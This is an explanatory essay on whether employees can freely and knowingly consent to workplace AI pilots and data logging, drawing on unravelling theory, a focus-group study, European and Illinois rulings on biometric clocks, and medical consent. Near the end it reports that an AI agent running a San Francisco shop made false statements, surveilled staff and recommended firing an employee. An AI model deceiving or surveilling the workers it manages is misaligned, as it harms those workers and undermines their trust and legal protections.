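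A ban can protect people's ability to refuse, so it is not always paternalistic. John Stuart Mill, who opposed forcing people to do things for their own good, still wanted to forbid overlong hours for child workers because "if permitted it may always be compelled", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He was writing about children, but adults can also lose the freedom to refuse once others have agreed.

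### How a voluntary scheme stops being voluntary

*Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) explains how this can happen without a threat from anyone. It uses a standard example from economics, in which a seller has a sealed crate that holds up to 100 oranges. She may stay silent about the number, but she faces heavy penalties for lying. A seller with 100 oranges will say so, because buyers would otherwise assume that she has fewer. Buyers then assume that a silent seller has 99 or fewer, so a seller with 99 speaks up too. This continues until buyers take silence to mean an almost empty crate. Economists call this unravelling.

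The insurer's log could unravel in the same way. Suppose that joining is voluntary and the log reveals how many errors each handler makes per 100 letters. Ten handlers make two errors, ten make four, ten make six and ten make eight. Their manager knows this spread but not who is who, so he assumes that anyone outside the log makes that group's average number of errors. Before anyone joins, that average is five, so handlers who make two or four errors join to look better. The average among the remaining 20 is then seven, so those who make six errors join too. The manager can then work out that the last ten make eight.

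Although joining was voluntary, the half of the team who make six or eight errors would have been better off if nobody had joined, because the manager would have assumed they made five. The pressure to join also grew over time. A handler who signed in the first week was choosing whether to share her record, but one who signed in the tenth week may have been trying to avoid looking as though she had something to hide.

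Peppet gave workplace examples of the same effect. If an employer can cheaply track exercise with a digital armband, it may think less of employees who decline to wear one. A student told him that another student had been telling interviewers she did not plan to have children in the next five years, which put pressure on every other female applicant to say something similar. Global Rainmakers, which was installing iris scanners across the Mexican city of León, expected the effect and welcomed it. One of its executives said that once masses of people have joined, opting out "puts more of a flag on you".

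On Nozick's 1974 account, the last handler to join still acts voluntarily, since each colleague was entitled to share her own record. Peppet doubted that disclosure under this kind of pressure is truly voluntary. He acknowledged the fair objection that poor performers may have no right to hide among good ones, just as bad drivers have no right to have careful drivers pay for their accidents. An employer may well be entitled to know how many errors its staff make, but then it can measure errors openly and defend the decision. If it calls the log voluntary, it gets the same information while leaving the responsibility with the people who signed.

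Unravelling is not inevitable, and it slows when sharing the information is expensive or when observers don't draw conclusions from silence. Before US law required nutrition labels, producers of low-fat salad dressings used them and producers of fattier ones did not, and shoppers could not tell how fatty an unlabelled dressing was.

Shared norms can also stop it. More than 700 American colleges let applicants decide whether to submit their scores on the SAT, an admissions test. In a study of about 3,000 applicants, women and African Americans were more likely to withhold their scores, even when the scores were reasonably good. The researchers suggested that many of them regarded the test as unfair. In the insurer's office, too, a manager would learn little from a refusal if plenty of careful handlers stayed out on principle. A specialist who can safely refuse therefore protects her colleagues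 by doing so, because her refusal makes theirs less revealing. Peppet was not optimistic about norms, because he thought they seldom form around information that is worth money.

He also considered three kinds of legal rule. A "don't ask" rule does little, because people with good news will volunteer it. A "don't tell" rule works for bank inspections, where disclosure could start a run on a weak bank, but it would be an odd limit on what workers may say about themselves. A "don't use" rule lets people share the information but limits what others may do with it. For the insurer, this would mean keeping the log out of appraisals, so that handlers with few errors gained nothing by joining and no one was worse off for staying out.

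### Fifteen people consider a wellbeing app

Discussions about a proposed system show how people experience these pressures. For *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (2023), Chowdhary, Kawakami and colleagues recruited 15 people from ten organisations in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and India. They held five focus groups, planned for about 90 minutes each, and one individual interview after a scheduling change. Participants included software developers, researchers, designers and people with union organising experience, and each received a $50 gift card.

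The researchers asked them to imagine that their employer had introduced Amellio, an invented app. It would collect data from their work device and a wearable sensor and then tell them about their own wellbeing. Nobody had to use it, but managers encouraged it. The groups judged Amellio's consent form by five conditions that Planned Parenthood, a US sexual health organisation, uses for consent to sex:

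- freely given, meaning without manipulation or pressure
- reversible at any time
- informed by a full understanding of what the person is agreeing to
- enthusiastic
- specific, so that a yes to one thing is not a yes to another

Chowdhary and colleagues sorted the obstacles to consent into four layers. The most basic was the employer's power. Participants said that employers control people's livelihoods, put profit first and guarantee little privacy. The next layer was the effect of that power on workers, who often do not know their rights, cannot negotiate or hold the company to account, and may feel they have to agree. Several participants described consent at work as something the employer expects or takes for granted. One thought a request to all staff would be fine and only singling people out would be coercive, which suggests that how an employer asks also matters.

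The other two layers concerned the technology. Sensor data can be sensitive even when each item looks harmless, and some participants doubted that software can read emotions from faces at all. The design also made consent difficult, because the form let people accept only everything or nothing, and they would have had to agree before they understood how the app worked. Participants also said that such services rarely let people revisit their choice.

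The groups disagreed about whether consent must be enthusiastic. Some said they often accept trade-offs without enthusiasm, and the researchers noted that a manager's encouragement makes enthusiasm at work hard to judge. Requiring enthusiasm seems too demanding for workplace tests. A handler who thinks the agent is mediocre but accepts a fair bonus for trying it has consented, even if she would rather be doing something else.

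The study is a good source of reasons but weak evidence of how common they are. All the participants were white or Asian and highly educated, with expertise in software, privacy or AI, and most worked in technology. None held a warehouse, care or call-centre job, so nobody could confirm or deny from experience one participant's claim that Amazon's warehouse workers can refuse a wearable device only by losing their job. The app was imaginary, so nobody risked anything by refusing it. Participants talked about penalties, but the study did not measure how likely or severe they expected these to be. Even people with marketable skills described pressure to agree, which counts against the idea that bargaining power removes the problem.

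Participants also suggested remedies. They wanted the technology to have a clear purpose and evidence behind it, and they wanted to consent to each function separately and get regular reminders to review their choices. One wanted to be treated like a shareholder, with some return for the data he gave. In the workplace, they wanted outside oversight, enforceable rules, time to think, and a guarantee that they would not be penalized for refusing. But one warned that frequent requests for consent would wear people down until they agreed to everything, and another doubted that companies would obey stricter laws.

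As a remedy, the researchers had suggested a conversation in which the worker could raise concerns with her manager and one of Amellio's developers. They paraphrase one participant with union experience as saying that attending would mean "outing yourself as someone with concerns". Other participants proposed meeting the manager as a group, or replacing the manager with a mentor who does not supervise the worker. Either change would make it harder to single out one person's doubts.

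Another participant wanted managers not to know who had signed up, because that knowledge can change what counts as normal. If managers cannot see who refused, they cannot draw conclusions from a refusal, and unravelling never starts. An app that reports only to its user could work this way. The insurer could not easily hide who took part in its pilot, because the handlers share an inbox and anyone can see who sends the agent's drafts. It could still have someone outside the team record who declined the log and give the team leader only totals.

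## How regulators have judged employee consent

European data protection authorities have decided disputes over whether workers consented freely. Most of these disputes concern fingerprint and face scanners at the time clock, which are much simpler than an AI agent. But the employers argued, much as the insurer might, that nobody had complained, that staff liked the new system, and that anyone could have said no.

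### What the GDPR requires

The authorities apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect across the EU in May 2018. The UK kept its own version after Brexit. Under Article 4(11), a person must agree "by a statement or by a clear affirmative action" for consent to be valid, so silence is not consent. Article 7 requires the organisation to be able to prove that the person consented, to keep its request separate from other matters in the same document, and to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. Anyone judging whether consent was free must take "utmost account" of whether the organisation made a contract conditional on consent to data use that the contract does not need.

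In Recital 43 of the GDPR, the legislators wrote that consent should not count where there is a "clear imbalance" between the person giving it and the organisation relying on it. They gave public authorities as the example and did not mention employers, although the European Commission's 2012 draft had.

The European Data Protection Board, in which national authorities agree on how to interpret the GDPR, considers staff consent "problematic" in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), because a worker can seldom refuse without "the fear or real risk of detrimental effects". Under that wording, a worker's fear is enough, so consent can be invalid even if the employer would never punish a refusal. The Board's examples of requests that workers cannot answer freely are switching on workplace cameras and filling in assessment forms.

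The Board left an exception for cases where a worker's answer has "no adverse consequences at all". Its example is a film crew working in part of an office. The employer asks everyone who sits there for consent to appear in the background, and those who refuse get equivalent desks elsewhere until the filming ends. This is an easy case because the filming has nothing to do with anyone's work and the employer learns nothing about the people who move.

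The Board's predecessor, an advisory committee known as WP29, had taken much the same view in its Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work. It wrote that employees are "seldom in a position to freely give, refuse or revoke consent". The committee meant this to cover freelancers too, which matters for platforms such as Outlier. It also concluded that when employers give staff fitness trackers as presents, the health data should go to the wearer and not to the employer, even if the wearer agrees to share it.

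Under the Board's guidelines, an organisation with several purposes must also let people accept or refuse each one separately, or their consent is not free. The Board gives the example of a retailer that uses a single request for both marketing emails and sharing customers' details with other companies in its group. The insurer would make the same mistake if one signature covered both improving the agent and sending the log to its supplier.

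The guidelines also allow some incentives. A shopper who withdraws consent to personalised discounts and goes back to receiving general ones has lost only a permissible incentive. But if an app stops working properly after its user withdraws consent to motion tracking, she has suffered a detriment, so her consent was never valid and the company must delete the data. A bonus for joining the pilot resembles the discount if it is added to what the worker would have earned anyway. This raises the baseline problem again, and the Board did not say how to find the baseline in a workplace where pay and bonuses change every year.

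### PwC's unnecessary consent forms

Greece's data protection authority, the Hellenic DPA (2019), fined PwC Business Solutions €150,000 over its requirement that employees consent to the processing of their personal data. The authority held that consent was the wrong legal basis and that PwC had treated its staff unfairly and without transparency. According to Foley Hoag's *Lessons Learned From The Greek Supervisory Authority's PwC Decision on Employee Data*, a union of accountants in the Athens region had brought the complaint, and the company had three months to comply.

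An employer doesn't need consent to process much of its routine staff data, such as the bank details it needs to pay wages. PwC's form therefore suggested a choice that employees did not have. According to JD Supra's list of the authority's holdings, a company must not make it appear that it relies on one legal basis when it relies on another. It also must not have employees declare that the legal basis is appropriate, because that would shift the burden of compliance to the employees.

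Collecting consent signatures as a precaution can itself be a breach. If the insurer asks its 40 handlers to consent to logging but intends to log those who refuse anyway, it misleads all of them. The authority also held that a company may not continue under a different legal basis after someone withdraws consent. Before asking, the insurer therefore has to decide whether it will accept refusals.

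The Greek position is stricter than the Board's. According to JD Supra, it is that workers' consent cannot be free at all, and that an organisation should rely on consent only when no other legal basis applies. But the GDPR lists its six legal bases without ranking them, and the Board's film crew example would make little sense if no worker could consent freely.

### Fingerprint clocks in the Netherlands and Belgium

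The GDPR gives extra protection to certain sensitive data, including health data and biometric data used to identify someone. An organisation may use such data only under one of a few exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent, which normally means a signed or similarly clear statement.

A Dutch company tried to rely on this exception. After a tip-off, inspectors from the Dutch authority arrived unannounced in November 2018 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete*, 2019). The company had stored the fingerprints of 337 current and former employees to stop abuse of the time clock. Workers could still clock in with an electronic tag, and many did. Of all the employers in these cases, this one seems to have had the strongest case, because its workers had a working alternative.

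The company still lost. It had no record of anyone's consent, and its director did not know whether anyone had asked for it, though he was sure that staff had a free choice. Several workers told the inspectors that scanning was compulsory or that the request for their fingerprints had surprised them. The company had announced in its staff handbook that it intended to switch entirely to fingerprints. Two workers said they had agreed orally, but the company could not show that their consent was free or informed.

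Workers who did not want to give a fingerprint had to talk to the director. This had happened only a few times, and each time the worker then gave one. The company later denied that these talks took place. If they did, they are stronger evidence than the tag, because they show what happened to workers who tried to decline.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the company €725,000. After the company objected, the authority's *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2020) upheld the finding but cut the fine to €50,000 because the pandemic had damaged the company's finances. The company had argued that all but one of its workers had shown their consent by using the scanner, and that it had announced the scheme in a New Year's speech. The authority replied that a one-sided announcement suggests an obligation, and that having an alternative does not prove that those who used the scanner consented to it. Nor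 could the company rely on its supplier's assurance that the scanner was lawful, since the supplier had a commercial interest in the answer. Companies that buy AI agents will receive similar assurances from their vendors.

Belgium's data protection authority, the Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit, ruled in *Beslissing ten gronde 114/2024* (2024) on a company where a fingerprint was the only way to clock in. About 200 people used the system, including 29 agency workers. New staff signed for a brochure on their first day, and the employer treated that signature as consent. But they had signed to confirm that they had received the brochure, which warned that their pay depended on clocking in. Under the work rules, anyone who did not clock in could face penalties.

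The employer pointed out that neither staff nor unions had commented on the new work rules, though staff could do so anonymously. It added that workers preferred fingerprints to badges and could have asked for another method. The authority's dispute chamber answered that a lack of protest does not establish explicit consent, and that neither the brochure nor the work rules mentioned any other method. It also noted that the man who complained had started as an agency worker, which made it even harder for him to object. The employer stopped using the fingerprint system after the inspection, but the chamber still found a breach.

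The employer's point about anonymous comments is fair. If 200 people can object anonymously and nobody does, that is some evidence that they don't mind. But it is evidence about the group's mood, and consent under the GDPR must come from each person. It would carry more weight as part of a consultation with the workforce than as proof of 200 individual decisions.

### Serco and the alternative nobody mentioned

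In February 2024 the UK's ICO ordered Serco Leisure and the trusts for which it runs leisure centres to stop checking staff attendance with face and fingerprint scans. The scans covered more than 2,000 employees at 38 sites. They had three months to stop and to destroy all biometric data that the law did not require them to keep. The ICO did not fine them.

Serco did not rely on consent, although the case often appears in discussions of employee consent. The law firm DLA Piper explains that the company relied on its employment contracts, its legitimate interests and its duties under employment law. It introduced the scanners in 2017 because it thought that paper sheets led to errors and that a minority of staff abused both the sheets and ID cards. The ICO was not convinced that scanning everybody was necessary, since Serco could have disciplined the few who cheated.

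The imbalance of power still counted against Serco. An employer that relies on its legitimate interests must normally let people object. The ICO found that staff were unlikely to feel able to say no, since Serco presented scanning as a condition of being paid and did not proactively offer another method. On DLA Piper's reading, Serco did not mention the alternatives even to an employee who complained. An employer that does not rely on consent must therefore still show that its staff could refuse.

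In its defence, Serco said that it had talked to employees beforehand, that the system was "well-received", and that outside lawyers had approved it (National Technology News, *ICO orders leisure firm to stop using facial recognition to monitor staff*). Even if all of this is true, a popular system can still leave a minority of workers with no way to opt out, and an employer that hears mostly from contented staff will struggle to notice this.

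In each of these cases, the authority looked at what a reluctant worker could actually have done. The Belgian company offered no other way to clock in. Serco had an alternative but did not tell workers about it, and workers who wanted the Dutch company's alternative had to see the director. None of the three could show that anyone had refused and carried on working as before.

Biometric Update's *Biometric time and attendance systems restricted by European data protection rules* reports that an employee in Germany received warnings for refusing to clock in by fingerprint. She sued, and a labour court ordered her employer to remove the warnings from her file. Colleagues who watched this happen might well have decided to give their fingerprints.

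### When an alternative undermines the scheme

An employee's consent isn't free unless the employer offers an equivalent alternative. But if an alternative exists, a regulator can ask why the employer needs the sensitive data at all, because under the Board's guidelines consent does not justify collecting data that the purpose does not require. In 2018 the Dutch state secretary for social affairs applied this reasoning to time clocks, telling parliament that employers must have an alternative to collecting sensitive data and offer only that alternative. The fingerprint company read her answer as permission to offer both, but the Dutch authority used it against the company.

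The dilemma almost rules out relying on consent for attendance checks, because an attendance system has to cover everyone and tags can do that too. A test does not have to cover everyone, since the insurer can learn how its agent performs from some of the team. If 20 handlers volunteer for the log and the others work without it, that does not show the log is unnecessary, because nobody can study corrections without recording someone's. Consent therefore suits a test better than it suits most of the systems regulators have ruled on. The insurer would still have to explain why it needs each handler's name and not just the corrected text.

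### Recordings and AI tools

Authorities have also ruled on technology closer to an AI agent, though these decisions mostly concerned notice and legal bases other than consent. Hungary's authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints in 2022 for using AI software to detect emotions in recorded customer calls, partly to improve the efficiency of the staff who took the calls. The bank had relied on its legitimate interests as the legal basis. In December 2024 the French authority fined a property company €40,000 for software that logged employees' inactivity and took screenshots of their computers.

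An AI tool that transcribes meetings has to capture them first, so the rules on recording apply. The Danish authority severely criticised an employer that had recorded its conversations with an employee. It considered such a recording so unexpected that the employer must normally announce it right before it starts (Mondaq, *When can an employer record conversations with its employee*). Austria's authority fined an advertising agency €6,300 in March 2026 for secretly recording a business meeting, according to Enforcement Tracker's *Advertising Agency* (2026), and a federal court upheld the decision. People can't consent to a recording they don't know about, and telling them about it doesn't make their consent free if avoiding the recording means missing the meeting.

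The Spanish authority dealt with the same difficulty at a contact centre that sent access codes to its employees' own phones. APD.cat's *Fine of €48,000 for using personal mobiles for work access tokens* (2026) reports that the employer could not prove any legal basis for this. The codes were a small intrusion, but a worker who withheld her number presumably could not log in. The insurer would put its handlers in a similar position if they could open claim files only through the agent.

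### Laws that accept employee consent

Some countries' laws expressly allow employers to rely on workers' consent. Section 12(3) of Denmark's Data Protection Act lets employers process employees' data on the basis of consent that meets the conditions of Article 7 of the GDPR. Danish employers therefore don't have to argue that workers are able to consent, but they must still show that the consent was freely given in each case.

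Under section 26(2) of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, a court judging whether a worker consented freely must consider her dependence on the employer and the circumstances in which she agreed. Her consent may be free in particular if it brings her a legal or economic advantage, or if she and her employer pursue the same interests. The usual examples include permission to use the company's computers for private purposes, and photographs for the intranet. Consent must normally be written or electronic, and the employer has to explain the purpose of the data processing and the right to withdraw.

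Germany's Federal Labour Court had already accepted in 2015, under the law that preceded the GDPR, that employees can validly consent. A man had agreed in writing to appear in his employer's promotional film and withdrew his consent after he left the company. The judges held that people can still decide for themselves after they take a job, and that German law forbids employers to punish those who refuse consent. They also ruled that he needed a plausible reason to withdraw, a requirement that would be hard to reconcile with the GDPR's right to withdraw at any time.

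The court's reasoning is a serious reply to the regulators. If the law already protects people who refuse, then regulators who assume that workers cannot refuse are assuming that the law does not work. The reasoning is weaker where retaliation is hard to prove. A worker can easily challenge a warning letter, but it is hard to show that a subtler penalty, such as being assigned duller cases, was a response to a refusal.

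The GDPR limits national rules like these. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about schools in the German state of Hesse that sought consent for pupils but not for teachers before live-streaming lessons. It held that courts must normally disregard a national employment rule that only repeats the GDPR. The Hessian rule resembled section 26(1) of the German act. Section 26(2) seems safer because it adds criteria, but consent must still be free under the GDPR. The Court applied similar reasoning to works agreements in its Workday judgment.

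Under these rules, the insurer could argue in Germany that a $500 bonus is an economic advantage and that the handlers share its interest in a drafting tool that works. Neither argument helps much with a log that managers can use to compare handlers' errors, because the insurer's and handlers' interests differ there.

### Decisions made by software alone

Article 22 of the GDPR applies if the agent decides something by itself. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

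Before relying on the third exception to let its agent assign cases, the insurer would have to ask whether an assignment affects a handler significantly enough. A single routine case would not, but a pattern of assignments that determines her bonus or rating might. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam treated Uber's automatic allocation of rides to drivers as a decision with a significant enough effect.

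If Article 22 applies, explicit consent is a weak basis because it must also be freely given, and the imbalance between employer and worker remains. A handler who has consented may still ask for a person to intervene, explain her view and contest the decision. The 37 willing handlers can't consent for the other three, and if the agent alone decides how to divide the shared inbox, it makes decisions about all 40.

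A decision may still count as automated even if a person approves whatever the agent proposes. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency's score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A team leader who always accepts the agent's assignments would be in much the same position as the lender.

ADVANT Beiten's *Privacy Ticker August 2026* (2026) reports a Dutch fine of about €825 million on Uber for automated decision-making, in a case about software that monitored drivers' conduct and customer ratings. The UK, by contrast, has relaxed its rules. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 largely limits the need for explicit consent or a comparable justification to significant decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. For other automated decisions, employers need an ordinary legal basis and must provide safeguards, including a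 way to reach a human being.

### Illinois accepts a signature as a condition of the job

Illinois takes nearly the opposite approach. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to tell people in writing that it is collecting their biometric data, why, and for how long, and then to obtain a written release. For employment, the act defines this release as "a release executed by an employee as a condition of employment". An employer may therefore tell its staff to sign or leave. Serco could have met this requirement for its scanners by giving the right notice and getting everyone's signature, and PwC's insistence on consent would have been unremarkable.

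The act relies on the labour market to protect workers, because people who dislike the scanner can work elsewhere. The Board rejected that reasoning for consumers. In its view, a company cannot show that consent to its service was free by pointing to a competitor's equivalent service, because the person's freedom would then depend on what other companies offer. The objection is stronger for jobs, which are harder to replace than an app, and strongest for people who already have a job.

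Illinois's biometric privacy law gives workers a stronger remedy than most Europeans have. They can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, and the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that they need not prove actual harm. In 2023 the same court held that every scan without a release was a separate violation, and the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it might owe its workers more than $17 billion. In 2024 the legislature limited each worker to a single recovery.

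The reduced Dutch fine came to about €148 for each of the 337 people whose fingerprints the company had stored, and the money went to the state. At the lowest Illinois rate, $1,000 each, they could have claimed $337,000 in total. European law sets a much higher standard for consent, but an employer that ignores it may pay less than one that ignores Illinois law. An Illinois employer can comply with a form that leaves workers no choice, though workers at least learn from it what the company is collecting.

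### What the insurer could ask its handlers to sign

Under the GDPR, the insurer could plausibly rely on consent for one part of its pilot, the detailed log of corrections. It should ask about the log separately from the drafting tool, and ask separately about sending the log to the supplier. The insurer should state the alternative in its request, so that handlers don't have to ask for it, as Serco's staff did. A handler who declines should not have to explain her decision to the team leader, and she should get the same mix of cases and the same targets as her colleagues, as the office workers in the Board's example got equivalent desks.

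The three handlers who do not want to take part could be the insurer's best evidence that consent was freely given. If they are still outside the log in the twelfth week, have ordinary ratings and have not been called to a meeting with the boss, the insurer can show a regulator that workers could refuse without penalty. None of the employers in the fingerprint and Serco cases could show that. If all three have signed by the third week, the regulator will ask why they changed their minds.

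Consent is much less useful for the assignment of cases, because the three cannot stay out of the shared inbox by refusing consent. The insurer could give them a real choice by setting up a separate inbox with a fair share of the claims and having a person assign their work, though this would be less convenient. If it will not do that, it should not ask them to consent to the agent's assignments, because it will go ahead whatever they answer, and it needs another legal basis for using their data.

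## What a worker would have to know before agreeing

Even if the insurer can show that its handlers were free to refuse the log, their consent counts only if they understood what they were agreeing to. The insurer may be unable to tell them, because it is running the test to find out how the agent will behave on its claims.

### Informed and specific consent

Consent is informed when a person has received and understood the facts that bear on her decision. Nobody can pass on every fact, so courts have had to decide which ones must be disclosed. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), an obstetrician had not told a diabetic woman about a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. They did, and her son was left with severe disabilities. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely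 to attach significance to it, or if they should know that this particular patient would.

The ruling does not bind employers, but its test fits their situation. A claims handler will want to know whether the log affects her rating and whether the agent could end up doing her job, but she probably cares little about how the agent works.

Consent is specific when it covers a definite purpose. The European Data Protection Board says this guards against "function creep", the gradual spread of data to uses the person did not expect. Its guidelines also list what people must know before they consent: who is responsible, the purpose of each operation, the kind of data, the right to withdraw, any use for automated decisions, and the risks of sending data to countries with weaker protection. The insurer could supply all of this without mentioning how many mistakes the agent makes, because the list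 covers the use of people's data, not their work.

### What a test leaves open

The insurer can say that the agent drafts letters, but not how often it will misread a policy or how much of a handler's day will be spent fixing its mistakes. The supplier's results with other clients are only a rough guide, since the insurer's policies and customers differ.

The supplier may also replace the agent's language model during the test. The screen and the product's name stay the same, but the new model may act in cases where the old one stopped to ask for permission. A handler who agreed in the first week could be working with a substantially different system by the seventh.

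The log's purpose can change without any change to the software. A manager could start using it to rate handlers. It also records in detail how experienced people settle claims, which a supplier would need to build an agent that settles them alone. Under Article 13 of the GDPR, an organisation must tell people before it uses their data for a new purpose, and their consent to the old purpose doesn't carry over. An insurer could try to avoid this by stating a purpose broad enough to cover all these uses, such as "improving our claims service", but WP29 wrote in 2013 that phrases such as "improving users' experience" are usually too vague to count as a specific purpose.

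### Can anyone consent to an unknown?

On one view, a person consents to an act under some description. If nobody can describe what the agent will do, a worker who agrees to the test has permitted nothing in particular. The Icelandic philosopher Vilhjálmur Árnason made a similar objection to plans for a national health database, arguing that consent becomes less informed as it becomes more general.

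Taken literally, this view would rule out the first human trials of any new drug, because researchers run them to find side effects they don't yet know. But volunteers know the procedure they are agreeing to, including the dose, the length of their stay, who will monitor them and what would end the trial. The objection is much stronger when the procedure isn't fixed in advance, for example if researchers reserved the right to try a different drug each week.

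Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill defend a rival view in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007). They treat consent as a waiver: a patient sets aside one of her surgeon's duties for one operation, while the others remain in force. She must know which protection she is giving up and why, and the surgeon must speak honestly and in terms she can understand. She doesn't need a complete account of the operation, and Manson and O'Neill argue that nobody could give one, because every description of an act leaves something out.

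Defenders of broad consent in medicine reason similarly. Broad consent is permission for a range of future research within stated limits. About 500,000 people gave it to UK Biobank, a store of blood samples and health data, between 2006 and 2010. They agreed to health-related research that nobody had yet designed, subject to ethical review, and they can withdraw. The GDPR's Recital 33 allows consent to whole areas of scientific research when organisers cannot fully state the purposes in advance. The insurer's pilot would probably not qualify as scientific research, since the Board reserves that term for projects that follow the methodological and ethical standards of their field.

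A handler could still give the insurer a waiver in Manson and O'Neill's sense. She might let it record her corrections for 12 weeks to improve the agent, on condition that it doesn't use them to rate her, doesn't pass them on, and deletes her name at the end. She doesn't know what the log will reveal about her, but her consent doesn't seem empty, because she knows what she has given up and what she has kept.

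The comparison with medicine fails on who enforces the limits of consent. UK Biobank can turn down a researcher whose project falls outside what the volunteers allowed, but the insurer would be interpreting limits that it wrote itself and would gain from relaxing. A company's practice can also depart from its promises, as it did when Meta's recording of employees did not match its announcement. A handler has fewer protections than a patient because her contract already requires her to follow lawful and reasonable instructions. The agent also affects her work all day, while a stored blood sample does not affect its donor's daily life. The waiver view therefore supports consent to the log only if somebody other than the insurer can check that the insurer keeps its promises.

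### What the insurer can settle beforehand

Much of what a handler would want to know is up to the insurer, so the insurer can settle it before the test starts. It can at least set a limit on the rest.

| What a handler would want to know | Can the insurer fix it in advance? |
|---|---|
| What the log records, who sees it and when the insurer deletes it | Yes |
| Whether the log counts in appraisals | Yes, by ruling it out in writing |
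| Whether her corrections go to the supplier | Yes, in the contract with the supplier |
| When the test ends and who can stop it early | Yes |
| Who answers to the customer for the agent's errors | Yes |
| Which model the agent runs on | Partly. The supplier may withdraw the model, but the insurer can promise notice of a change |
| Whether the results will lead to job cuts | Partly. It can rule out cuts for a set period, or admit that it is considering them |
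| How often the agent will make mistakes | No, but it can set an error rate at which the test stops |
| How long corrections will take | No, but it can lower her targets to make room for them |

A handler can reasonably accept not knowing the agent's error rate, much as a drug volunteer accepts unknown side effects, if the test has a stopping point. Job cuts are a harder case because the insurer may not have decided whether to make any. Most handlers would still attach great significance to the possibility, so by the *Montgomery* test the insurer should tell them. Employers have an obvious reason not to, since few people will carefully correct an agent that may replace them.

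### Asking again when the agent changes

Instead of seeking a single broad permission, an employer can ask people again whenever something changes. Medical researchers call this dynamic consent. In a 2015 paper of that name, Jane Kaye and colleagues described it as a digital interface through which participants follow how researchers use their data and revise their choices over time. A handler with such an interface could agree to the log in the first week, learn in the seventh that the supplier has a new model, and decide again.

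Suppose the supplier updates the agent every week, and each time the insurer asks separately about the drafts, the log and the transfer to the supplier. Over 12 weeks each handler would receive 36 requests, which at five minutes each would take three hours per handler and 120 hours for the team. Few people would still be reading by the twentieth request, a problem that a participant in the wellbeing-app study predicted and critics of dynamic consent in medicine have warned about. Handlers who agreed without reading would be no better informed than if they had signed a vague form.

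The insurer could ask workers for consent less often by agreeing beforehand which changes require asking again. These would include a new model, a new recipient for the log, a new power to act without approval and any use in appraisals, but not corrections to the agent's spelling. The insurer would have to word the list carefully, because suppliers will be tempted to call their updates minor.

Asking for consent again is also of limited use if the supplier has withdrawn the old version. A handler who liked the first model can only accept the new one or leave the test. If she doesn't answer, the insurer needs a way for her to work without the agent by Monday.

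### A shop with an AI agent as manager

Some employees already work under an AI agent that is being tested to see how it behaves. In April 2026, the startup Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. The company had given an agent called Luna internet access, a corporate card and a $100,000 budget, and told it to open the shop and hire people. According to Blooloop's *Andon Market*, Luna posted the job listings and interviewed applicants by phone.

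Applicants therefore learned about the job from the AI agent being tested, which was not a reliable source. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists false statements by the agent, surveillance of the staff and a mistaken attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan. It is an entry in an incident database, and software generates its text from news coverage.

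Fortune (2026) reports that the staff are employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay, fair wages and full legal protection. In the launch post that Blooloop quotes, the lab qualified this arrangement with the words "For now". In its own blog post, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, Luna answered "technically yes" when asked whether it could fire staff.

In August, an employee managed by Luna, an AI agent, was fired. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the employee had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days led to a formal warning, but the handbook dropped out of Luna's memory and it kept excusing the employee. Andon Labs then told Luna to search its memory for the rules and to consider whether the employee was the right fit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* adds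 that Luna recommended the dismissal and that people at the lab reviewed it and carried it out.

The lab wrote afterwards that "we weren't sure that current AI models would make this decision". So in April it could have told applicants that the agent had the power to recommend dismissal, and under which rules, but not whether the agent would use that power. On the waiver view this would be enough, provided that applicants also knew who made the final decision, which was less clear. According to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, which relays a report by Time, the company said that its human managers step in only when the agent makes an illegal or unethical decision. Yet the lab intervened when the agent excused lateness, which is neither illegal nor unethical. An employee who relied on the company's statement would have misjudged how much control the humans kept.

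The model has also changed. The Star says that Luna ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in August, while The Next Web names the less powerful Sonnet 4.6. By December, a tablet in the shop was labelled Claude Fable 5.2, as a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows. This matters to the staff because when Andon Labs replayed the lateness case on other models, the most advanced ones also chose dismissal, while weaker ones hesitated more. A change of model can therefore make a manager stricter even if the handbook stays the same.

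Applicants might not have learned what the job would be like even from an accurate description. One employee told Pirate Wires, in *The First Human Fired by AI*, that it was the easiest job he had ever had, and called his supervisor "a damn near non-entity". According to Ynet, others found working under the agent "nauseating and disgusting".

### Agents that stand in for a manager

Luna was openly a machine, but staff face a different gap in their knowledge when an agent speaks as their own manager. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined what they call manager clone agents in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, first circulated in 2025. Developers train these agents on a manager's messages and past decisions so that they can attend meetings, answer questions or approve requests in the manager's place. The messages include exchanges with her staff, so the agent may also be trained on some of what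 workers wrote to her.

The researchers held six two-hour workshops with 13 managers and 10 workers from industries including technology, media, healthcare and government. Each participant wrote a short story about a future workplace with such agents, and the others responded in their real-life roles. Participants thought the agents could stand in at meetings, carry information up and down the hierarchy, help get through routine approvals, and give guidance when the manager was busy.

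Some workers said they would often be unable to tell whether a message came from the manager or the agent. One expected to take the blame if she followed the agent's advice and it backfired. Managers feared being held responsible for statements they had never made.

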